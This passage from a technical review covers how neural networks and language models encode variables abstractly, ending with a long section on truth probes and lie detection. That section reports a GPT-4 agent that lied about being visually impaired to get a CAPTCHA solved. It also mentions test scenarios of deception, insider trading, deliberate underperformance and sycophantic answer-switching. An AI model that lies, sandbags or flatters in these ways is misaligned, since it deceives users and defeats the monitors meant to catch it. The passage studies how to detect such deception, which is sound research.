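In the example, the signal mode's exponential growth rate is 32 times that of the interaction mode (1/0.0312). If both modes start at a ten-billionth of the strength at which growth slows, the interaction mode about doubles while the signal mode grows ten-billion-fold. The cosine is then almost exactly 1. Later the signal mode's growth slows, the interaction mode catches up, and the cosine falls towards 0.70.

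Yang and colleagues prove that this overshoot occurs whenever ν_x ν_y is below 1. The cosine peaks arbitrarily close to 1 when the starting weights are small enough, but barely rises above its final value when they are very large. The time it spends near 1 also grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. A researcher who stops training during that period could mistake a temporary geometry for the final one.

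### Depth and non-linearity

Adding hidden layers gives the targets more influence. With L hidden layers, the last one approaches a cosine given by

arctanh α_final = [arctanh α_x + L · arctanh α_y] / (L + 1)

where α_x and α_y are the cosines in the inputs and targets. For the same inputs and targets as before, the final cosine is 0.70 with one hidden layer, 0.80 with four and 0.83 with nine, and it can never exceed the targets' 0.85. Depth helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Within a trained network of this kind, the cosine also rises from layer to layer.

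Activation functions work in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues compare the cosine just before and just after the activation function in very wide networks. They prove that

α_after = A · α_before, with 0 ≤ A ≤ 1

for leaky ReLU, a family that includes ordinary ReLU, and for erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. Neither can strengthen a positive cosine. For instance, suppose the summed inputs to a layer encode shape and colour as a perfect square centred on zero, with no variation within each class. Their formula gives a cosine of only 0.47 after ReLU. Erf preserves the square, because it turns opposite inputs into opposite outputs and so keeps opposite corners opposite.

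Non-linear networks can still become more abstract with depth under this law, because the weights between activation functions can raise the cosine again. Activation functions are still needed for tasks such as XOR, which a linear network cannot solve.

The two activation functions also affect what a network learns. With erf, the final cosine before the activation function stays close to the linear law. With ReLU, it depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, as Alleman and colleagues observed. Even if the targets have no interaction mode, an ordinary ReLU network reaches a cosine of 1 only when ν_x is at most 1. As ν_x grows above 1, the cosine falls towards −1, where the coding direction is completely reversed.

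### Assumptions and tests on images

These results rest on strong assumptions:

- There are only two variables, both binary.
- Swapping the two values of either variable leaves the similarities between stimuli unchanged. This symmetry rules out trapezoids and slanted parallelograms, the arrangements in which a decoder can fail despite parallel coding vectors.
- The output weights are always at their optimum, as if they learned much faster than the rest of the network.
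- In the results on depth, the network is linear and its layers grow in step.
- In the results on activation functions, the network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on networks that break several of these assumptions. They trained small convolutional networks on pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres, randomly varying the floor colour, wall colour, object size and object orientation. In one network, the cosine for shape rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. In others, the peak cosine was lower with larger starting weights, and the final cosine was higher in networks with more layers, and in later layers than in early ones. These results match the direction of the theory's predictions but do not test its exact values.

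The effect of activation functions was tested in DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, by replacing the activation function in one block at a time with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The cosine for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. A similar change in the language model Gemma 4 raised the cosine for translation pairs. The proof does not cover GELU, the smooth function similar to ReLU that both models use.

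The theory's results on depth also fit the macaque recordings in which decoders transferred better in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4. The cosines were about 0.68 higher there for both limbs and naturalness. But two brain areas are a weak test of a law about layers, and they differ in more than their position in the visual pathway.

### Combining learned rules in new ways

An abstract code should help when familiar rules appear in a new combination. If changing one rule always shifts the activity by the same vector, a network can represent the new combination by adding shifts it has already learned. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in people and networks.

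The experiment had 64 tasks, each combining one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. For example, a person might judge whether two stimuli were both red and respond with the left index finger. Participants practised four tasks that together included all twelve rules, then performed practised and new tasks in a brain scanner. They were 87.7% correct on practised tasks and 84.2% correct on new ones, compared with 25% for guessing. They were slightly more accurate on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised task than on those that shared only one (84.9% against 83.5%).

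The researchers computed a PS for each type of rule in every region of the cortex. Significant scores averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, mainly in higher visual and attention areas; 0.22 for logical rules, mainly in frontal and parietal areas; and 0.29 for motor rules, mainly in areas that control movement. The motor scores may partly reflect the movements themselves, since a given motor rule requires the same fingers whatever the rest of the task. Parallel codes were present while people generalized well, but the scans do not show that the codes caused them to do so.

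Ito and colleagues varied prior knowledge directly in networks. They gave some networks preliminary training on single rules, on pairs of rules or on both, then tested all the networks on the 64 full tasks without further training. Accuracy was 23% for networks with no preliminary training, 32% for those trained on single rules, 71% for those trained on pairs and 92% for those trained on both. Networks without preliminary training needed up to 4.2 times as many examples in total to match those trained on both.

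All three kinds of preliminary training raised the PS. While networks learned both single rules and pairs, the PS and accuracy on the full tasks rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract codes directly improved generalization. But any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated, and the PS and accuracy were less clearly linked across groups. Adding single rules to pairs raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without significantly increasing the PS, so preliminary training must have improved something besides parallel coding.

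Parallel codes appeared in similar places in people and networks. In networks with three hidden layers, the PS peaked in the first layer for sensory rules, in the second for logical rules and in the last two for motor rules. This order resembles the progression from sensory to motor areas in the cortex. Any network that receives stimuli as input and selects a finger as output would probably show a similar order.

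## Do language models encode a hidden task context abstractly?

Networks that learn many tasks about the same variables tend to develop abstract codes, and *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports this for GPT-2-style transformers. A pretrained language model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. Zeng and Wang tested whether such models then encode the task's hidden context abstractly. They turned the patients' reversal task into text and measured cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) in eleven open-weight models. The context code was more abstract in sessions where a model inferred that the context had switched, but this comparison is confounded with model size.

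### The reversal task as text

Each trial is one line with a made-up word, a response and a reward, such as "baf left $25". Each session uses four newly drawn words so that a model can't rely on their meaning. Each word has one correct response, left or right, which earns $25 or $5. As in the patients' version, all four correct responses reverse without notice after each block of 15 to 32 trials. A session has 10 to 16 blocks.

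The model's input is all the earlier lines and the current word. Zeng and Wang compare the model's scores for "left" and "right" as the next word and take the higher-scoring one as its response. They then complete the line with the correct response and its reward, regardless of the model's response. The input therefore never includes the model's mistakes, and the first sign of a switch is a line that contradicts earlier ones.

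As with the patients, the test of inference is the model's answer to the next word that appears for the first time in the new context. A model that relearns word by word will give the old answer. A session counts as showing inference if accuracy on these trials, one per switch, is significantly above 50%. Zeng and Wang exclude sessions in which the model had not learned the rule by the end of each block.

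The criterion is hard to meet because there are so few of these trials. A session with 12 switches needs ten correct answers, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would reach that only about one time in four. If the models were relearning word by word, their accuracy would be near 0, but it averaged 0.45. Many sessions classed as lacking inference must therefore have involved some transfer, or at least some uncertainty about the old rule.

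The open-weight models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions. People showed it significantly more often, and commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than the open ones. But the human sample included only sessions with at least 80% overall accuracy, which probably removed many people who did not infer. Someone who relearns four words after every switch makes about four errors per block, which limits their accuracy to about 83%, just above the cutoff.

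The low rate isn't a general limit of language models either. The open models date from 2024 and were given only the lines of the task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all but one of the tested models outperformed people in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, where the rule for matching cards also changes without notice.

### Transfer between words

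Zeng and Wang recorded activity twice in each trial, once just before the word appeared and once after it appeared but before the response. They joined the activity of all layers except the first and last into one vector, and kept only correct trials. To test whether the context code depends on the word, they trained context decoders on trials with some words and tested them on trials with others. The table gives the results from after the word appeared.

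| | With inference | Without inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context, ordinary decoding | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| Context, CCGP | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| Context, PS | 0.495 | 0.407 |
| Word, CCGP | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word, PS | 0.954 | 0.966 |

The differences for context were significant, while decoding of the word itself was near ceiling in both groups. The models' responses can't explain the transfer, because a decoder that had learned "left" and "right" instead of the context would fail on words that require the opposite response.

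However, the ordinary decoder improved almost as much as CCGP. The context decoder's accuracy fell by 0.012 on new words with inference and by 0.034 without. The groups therefore differ mainly in how well a decoder can read context at all, rather than in whether the code carries over to new words.

Zeng and Wang also computed CCGP over the standard 16 splits, after sorting trials by context, response and reward. On correct trials these are the same eight conditions as before, because each of the four words in a context has a different combination of response and reward. Yet the CCGP of context was only 0.666 with inference and 0.576 without.

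Strong coding of the words can lower this score. Suppose the activity encodes the word and nothing else:

- In 12 of the 16 splits, the two held-out conditions involve different words, such as A in context 1 and B in context 2. The training data then contain A only in context 2 and B only in context 1, so the decoder gets both held-out conditions wrong.
- In the other four splits, both held-out conditions involve the same word. The decoder treats them alike, so it is right half the time.

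The average is 0.125, so a model can encode context fairly well even when the score is just above 0.5. One of Zeng and Wang's controls fits this explanation. The CCGP and PS of context partly recovered when they removed the directions that encode word, response and reward, but not when they removed the same number of random directions.

### Higher layers and larger models

The context code was strongest in the top third of the layers, where the CCGP of context between words was 0.916 with inference and 0.814 without, and the PS was 0.534 and 0.451. The code for the word was already well established in the lowest third. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 27B when it was given sequences from a grid world. As the text grew longer, the model's middle and late layers reorganized to reflect the grid, while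 an early layer did not change.

In the lowest third of the layers, ordinary decoding of context also rose significantly, from 0.346 without inference to 0.449 with it. But both values are below chance, so the rise isn't evidence that these layers encode context. Tight clusters of activity for each word can produce below-chance scores, because setting aside test trials unbalances the training set within a cluster.

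Larger models inferred the switch more often. Across the eleven models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the inference rate correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.83. The geometric measures of context were less strongly related to size. After the word appeared, their rank correlations with size were not significant (0.49 for CCGP and 0.40 for PS). Before the word appeared, the rank correlation for PS was significant, at 0.66.

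Trends of this kind need careful checking. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined several claimed parallels between brains and language models and traced one apparent scaling law to the units of the intervention and an arbitrary choice of settings. Only one of three further parallels was consistent across all the tested models.

The link between size and inference also affects the main comparison, because the sessions with inference come disproportionately from larger models. Zeng and Wang's significance test shuffles the labels "with inference" and "without inference" across all sessions, rather than within each model, so a difference between models can look like an effect of inference. Suppose small models always have a CCGP of 0.75 and show inference in 10% of sessions, while large models always have a CCGP of 0.90 and show inference in 50%. With equal numbers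 of sessions from each, the average CCGP is 0.875 with inference and 0.804 without, a difference of 0.071, although CCGP and inference are unrelated within every model. Zeng and Wang observed a difference of 0.096 between words.

Their other controls, such as equalizing the overall strength of the activity, do not hold the model constant. An analysis of error trials comes closer to doing so, because it compares correct and incorrect trials from sessions with inference. The context code was less abstract on error trials, especially as measured by PS. But the first trial after every switch is bound to be an error, and the model's activity should still reflect the old context, so labelling that trial with the new context lowers the scores even if the format of the code is unchanged. Unlike Bernardi and colleagues, Zeng and Wang do not describe excluding the trials just after a switch.

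### A context code without inference

Before the word appeared, the CCGP of context was 0.911 in sessions where the model made the inference and 0.884 in sessions where it did not. The context decoder thus generalized across conditions in both kinds of session, so an abstract representation of context, at least by this measure, was not sufficient for inference.

At this point in the trial, however, CCGP is barely a test of abstraction. The model has no information yet about which word is coming, or which response and reward will go with it. Conditions that share a context should therefore have the same average activity, so leaving out a condition is little different from leaving out random trials. Ordinary decoding was indeed almost the same as CCGP, at 0.921 with inference and 0.895 without. The monkey study avoided this problem by using the previous trial's value and action.

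The PS before the word rose from 0.598 without inference to 0.702 with it. If conditions in the same context have the same average activity, the true coding vectors are already parallel, and only estimation error keeps the PS below 1. A stronger context signal would then raise the PS without making the true vectors any more parallel.

Slow updating may explain how a model can have a good context code and still fail the inference test. The scores come from correct trials throughout the session, most of them well after a switch, but the model has to make the inference within the first few trials of a block. A model that updates its context code slowly could therefore have a high CCGP and show no inference, although its scores would be somewhat lower because activity early in a block would still reflect the old context. Measuring the code just before each inference trial would help separate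 how quickly the model updates it from how it represents context.

Language models can also hold the right information without using it. Opiełka (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, reports that a model may correctly represent a concept such as "antonym" and still give the wrong answer.

### Training on task sequences

Zeng and Wang next trained the models in two ways and compared each trained model with its own base version, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. Both methods trained small sets of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

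| | Base models | Trained on sequences | Trained with geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

In the first method, the models learned to predict the responses and rewards in complete task sequences. Training, validation and evaluation each used different words, so the models could not succeed by memorizing them. Training skipped the first trial after each switch, when the correct answer is unpredictable. It included the later trials on which Zeng and Wang measure inference, so the models practised that inference directly.

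The geometry changed along with behaviour. Averaged over the models, context's CCGP over the standard splits rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and its PS from 0.481 to 0.638, mainly in the middle and higher layers. Ordinary decoding also rose, from 0.750 to 0.869, so the training made context easier to decode as well as more consistently encoded. In Wójcik and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, only transfer improved as the monkeys learned.

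Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, found that GPT-2 fine-tuned on a context-dependent decision task relied heavily on what it had learned in pretraining, especially in its later layers. Training on the reversal task may likewise produce the new geometry by strengthening a context code that the base models already have.

### Rewarding parallel coding directions

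The second method trained the models with a loss computed from their internal activity instead of from text prediction. Zeng and Wang sorted the activity at each word by context, correct response and reward, and averaged it within each combination to get eight centroids. For each of these three variables, they computed the coding vector at all four settings of the other two. The loss fell as the cosines between each variable's four vectors approached 1.

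Training with this loss raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first inference trial rose by 0.206 when the loss applied to the higher layers, by 0.166 for the middle layers, and by 0.048, which was not significant, for the lower layers. Because the gain depended on which layers the loss applied to, it is unlikely to be just an effect of extra training.

More parallel directions could have caused the improvement, but the loss could also have helped in other ways. Sorting the activity requires the true context and the correct response on every trial, so the loss gives the models information about the answers even though it doesn't require the models to produce them as text. To make the response vectors parallel, a model has to encode which response is correct when it reads the word, and that alone could make the answer easier to produce. The models also improved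 later in the test window, with accuracy at its end rising from 0.71 to 0.82, which suggests that they became better at the task in general.

The loss also doesn't directly encourage the context direction to be the same for every word. It compares contexts while holding the response fixed, but the response to any given word reverses when the context switches. Ignoring the reward, let c be the coding vector for context and r the coding vector for the response. Switching the context then shifts the activity for one word by c + r, and for a word with the opposite response by c − r. If c and r are perpendicular and equally long, these two shifts are also perpendicular, even though the loss is at its minimum.

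Two experiments that Zeng and Wang do not report would narrow down the explanation. One would apply the loss with shuffled condition labels, and the other would apply it to context alone, leaving out response and reward.

### Two timers in the same text

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, studied two hidden variables that a model could track while reading ordinary sentences. The text switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, house and field, every four. One variable, the language "timer", was the number of sentences since the last change of language, and the other, the topic timer, was the number since the last change of topic. In ten pretrained models, decoders distinguished three values of each timer, with an average accuracy of 90% for language and 49% for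 topic, where chance is 33%.

The researchers measured how the activity shifted when one timer advanced, at each value of the other timer. The cosine between these shifts is a parallelism score (PS) with a fixed pairing. They also compared the same shift in two separate halves of the documents, which shows how much noise alone lowers the cosine.

| | Across values of the other timer | Between halves of the documents |
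|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 0.855 | 0.889 |
| Topic timer | 0.331 | 0.587 |

The direction of the language timer hardly depended on the topic timer. Noise explains part of the topic timer's low cosine, but not all of it. The second column is a useful addition to the PS. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap between Zeng and Wang's PS of 0.495 for context and 1 comes from noise and how much comes from differences in direction between words.

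Overall, the interaction between the two timers accounted for 10.1% of the variance among the centroids. Noise alone would produce 5.2% if the timers' effects were purely additive, and shuffling the labels gave about 50%. The code was therefore close to factorized, but not perfectly. The interaction's share showed no consistent trend with model size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

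Zhang and Marin-Llobet then altered the activity directly. Moving it from the centroid of one timer value to that of another changed the decoded value as intended in 94.2% of cases. For the language timer, they also checked the output by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to an English and a German continuation. Position in the switching schedule affected the relative probabilities in all ten models. But moving the activity from value 1 to value 2 changed them no more than an equally large shift along the topic timer did. The test covered one transition, at one layer and one position in each sentence, so other interventions might still work.

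### Similar shapes in different places

Several related studies measure representational geometry without testing whether decoders transfer. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) gave eight models labelled sentences and asked them to label new ones. Accuracy was higher when the two classes were more separable in the final layer, with a correlation of 0.83 across models, tasks and numbers of examples. The classes became more separable, but that doesn't show whether a decoder trained in one condition would work in another.

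Other researchers compare the distances between concepts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B named things from their descriptions. As the number of examples in the prompt grew from 1 to 24, the pattern of similarities between concepts approached the one the model formed with 120 examples, and accuracy rose with it. A decoder can fail completely even when this pattern stays the same, because rotating all the activity after the decoder is trained preserves the similarities.

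Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that models represented the numbers 1 to 9 in much the same relative arrangement whether the text was about counting, comparison or arithmetic. But in the model they examined most closely, the main directions of activity in one task typically captured less than 20% of the variance in another. A linear map fitted between two tasks could largely align their number representations. A number decoder trained on one task would probably need that map to work on the other.

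## Do truth probes transfer across statements, prompts and tasks?

Truth became the main test case for transfer in language models because a general truth probe would be useful. Models sometimes produce statements that they seem to represent as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent based on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by claiming to be visually impaired. Its private reasoning included "I should not reveal that I am a robot". A probe that reads truth from a model's activity might catch such a lie even if the reasoning were hidden.

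Such a probe is useful only if it transfers, because researchers can train it only on statements they already know to be true or false but need it most for statements they can't check. Each new topic, sentence form or motive for lying is a new condition. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds that even a reliable lie detector would score only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

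A truth probe may detect whether a statement in the input is true, whether an answer the model generated is correct, or whether the model is lying, meaning that it asserts something it represents as false. An honest mistake is an incorrect answer but not a lie. A probe for one of these targets can therefore fail on another simply because the labels mean different things.

### Failure on negated statements

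Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a truth probe transfers between topics. They ran 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, through a language model. They trained the probe, a small non-linear network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth (as described in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025). The probe did well on the unseen topics, which suggested that the model encoded truth similarly across topics.

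Few of those statements contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy on two topics left out of training.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
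|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Last | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six scores on negations are worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including those whose negations they used for testing, and on negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy on negations rose only to between 0.53 and 0.63. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in general.

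Marks and Tegmark suggested "close association" as a candidate. Beijing and China are closely associated, and "The city of Beijing is in China" is true. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association intact. The probability of the text follows a similar pattern. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

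Marks and Tegmark also compared the directions from false to true for affirmative and negated city statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions were opposite in early layers, then became roughly perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one.

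### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this pattern into a simple model. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activity as

activity = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the mean for statements of the same topic and polarity, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a "polarity-sensitive" direction. This matches the expansion for four centroids, with truth in place of context. The coding vector of truth is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones.

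A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate t_G from t_P, because the two always change together in those statements. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, the probe's direction is perpendicular to the coding vector for negated statements, so the probe's AUROC on negated statements is 0.5.

The direction t_P may not represent truth. The product τ·p is +1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, which are the statements that are true once any "not" is removed. A model that only encoded whether terms such as Beijing and China belong together would also have this direction. t_P is therefore a natural counterpart of Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

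Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The direction t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC close to 1. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Two dimensions were also enough for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations. These two dimensions accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the average activity for true and false statements, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activity.

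Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, so the researchers built a classifier that takes polarity into account. It was 94% accurate on unseen topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression (95%), when both were trained on affirmative and negated statements.

The researchers gave the model role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and sorted its 208 replies by hand. The new classifier distinguished the 49 clear lies from the 55 clearly honest replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The other half of the replies were ambiguous or fitted neither category, so accuracy in ordinary use would probably be lower.

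### The same probe at different layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on other such statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

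The lengths of the two directions explain the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the cosine between the two coding vectors of truth is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58. When noise is low, this cosine is enough to bring the AUROC close to 0. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%, which gives a cosine of 0. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more of the variance than t_P did.

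Bürger and colleagues had therefore studied the layer where the two directions happened to be equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition within the model rather than a universal property of truth. The formula still works on both sides of the transition, with different lengths for t_G and t_P.

The probe's AUROC on the kind of statement it was trained on was nearly perfect before, during and after the transition, so testing it only on such statements would not have revealed any of this.

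### Differences between models

Whether a probe transfers to negations also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They probed each model at the layer where true and false statements were best separated relative to the spread within each group.

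| Model | Topics on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures came from the model rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which can include weak results. They also tested each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, near where t_G overtakes t_P, so probes from a deeper layer might have transferred better. Larger models might simply complete this transition earlier relative to their depth.

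A control experiment supports the view that the structure comes from the models, not the probes. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones lowered AUROC on statements about animals from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, even though the probes were trained and tested on the same topic.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way pretraining could produce such structure. In their training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model can therefore predict later text better if it represents whether earlier statements are true. A one-layer transformer trained on such data memorized individual facts within a few steps, but only much later came to separate true from false statements linearly.

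### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues next trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on both affirmative and negated statements and tested them on other statements and tasks. The probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" statements on three of the six topics. They also transferred to answers to exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), to answers based on a passage in the prompt, and to detecting whether a summary was faithful to its document.

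Including example questions in the prompt generally improved the probes' performance. AUROC was almost the same whether all five examples had correct answers or three had wrong ones. The probes therefore responded to the final question and answer rather than to how truthful the prompt was overall.

For trivia questions, the model generated the answers itself, so the probes had to transfer from the truth of a statement to the correctness of the model's own answer. They did transfer, but weakly. Of all the answers sampled, 55% were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, so it kept about 93% of the correct ones but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

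### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with placing the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Truth was still decodable with the question, but for simple factual statements the probe directions with and without it were almost perpendicular. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with it, and always did badly on harder counting statements. Differently worded requests to judge a statement gave very similar directions.

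The word "Answer" caused much of the shift. When the researchers kept the question but removed this word, the probes were again closely aligned with those for the bare statement. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. "Answer" may make the model prepare its reply, in which case the activity would encode the word it is about to produce as well as the truth of the statement.

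Asking the model for a judgement also improved transfer between some tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred only weakly to factual statements when the model simply read them. When the prompt asked the model to judge them, the probe's average AUROC on facts was 0.96. Adding an irrelevant phrase or an instruction to read the sentence, each followed by "Answer:", did not have this effect. In Google's Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting rather than arithmetic.

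A probe's direction can therefore change without a loss of transfer between tasks. If a new prompt rotates the truth direction in the same way for every task, a probe trained on the old prompt will work less well, but probes trained on the new prompt can still transfer between tasks.

### Statements that take several steps to check

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Some statements required only recalling where cities are. Others gave a list and asserted, for example, that exactly two of the five cities were in Germany. Probes trained on simple city statements transferred well in the later layers to negations and conjunctions, but poorly to lists of five or six cities.

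Transfer was still poor when the probe was trained on a more similar task. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The model's activations on five-city lists contained the information, but in a direction that the transferred probe missed. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting.

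The results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. Probes trained on two-operation sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation sums. But with one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on other three-operation sums. This suggests a weak signal as well as a changed direction. A model of this size may not be able to finish such a calculation without writing down the steps. Poulis and colleagues did not measure how often the models could judge the statements correctly. Their harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes.

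### Is the model's own answer correct?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether an answer a language model had just generated was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and had another language model mark the answers. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

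Probes transferred between some general-knowledge datasets, but most other transfers reduced AUROC substantially. The cosine similarity between probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. It exceeded 0.7 for the trivia dataset TriviaQA and the general-knowledge dataset Natural Questions, and probes transferred well between these two. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with a probe's performance relative to a probe trained on the test dataset.

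"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activity space usually have cosines within about 0.03 of zero. The plain cosine can also make probes look more different than they are, which is why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer better. The poor AUROC on most new datasets is therefore stronger evidence for a change between tasks than the cosines are.

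Even probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly. Azizian and colleagues also used data from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes, but this did not match a probe trained on the seventh either. More complicated probes, which could send different inputs to different subnetworks, did no better.

Thresholds transferred unreliably too. On unseen datasets, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method for choosing the threshold lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers. The activity for different datasets formed separate clusters, so large offsets between them probably contributed to the poor transfer.

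The choice of target may explain part of the failure. A model can recognize "Rome is the name of a country" as false when it reads the statement, but it may not represent its own wrong answers as wrong. A probe would then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which may differ between a half-remembered fact and an arithmetic mistake.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of statements with Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote or adapted five kinds of statements, which were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within fiction (such as "Peter Pan can fly") or as ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. The probes also detected deception in some earlier tests, which included scenarios about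 insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

The probes failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The honest examples used the same questions and biographies, but the user agreed with the model's original answer. A probe trained on such data could distinguish these lies from the honest answers almost perfectly.

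The switches may not all have been lies. Someone who changes an answer after a physics professor disagrees may have been persuaded. If the model treated the expert's opinion as evidence, it might no longer have represented its new answer as false, and a truth probe should then not flag it. The model switched more often when it was less confident, as one would expect from persuasion. Ying and colleagues found similar results using only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but it could have been persuaded on those too.

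The other exception was the set of statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest. The labels for this set were reversed, which explains the AUROC of about 0.28 mentioned earlier.

Training after pretraining seems to change how sycophantic lies relate to other falsehoods. In the base (pretrained-only) versions of Llama's 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, they reached 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the additional training could have caused the shift and the sycophancy independently. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

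### Training on everything at once

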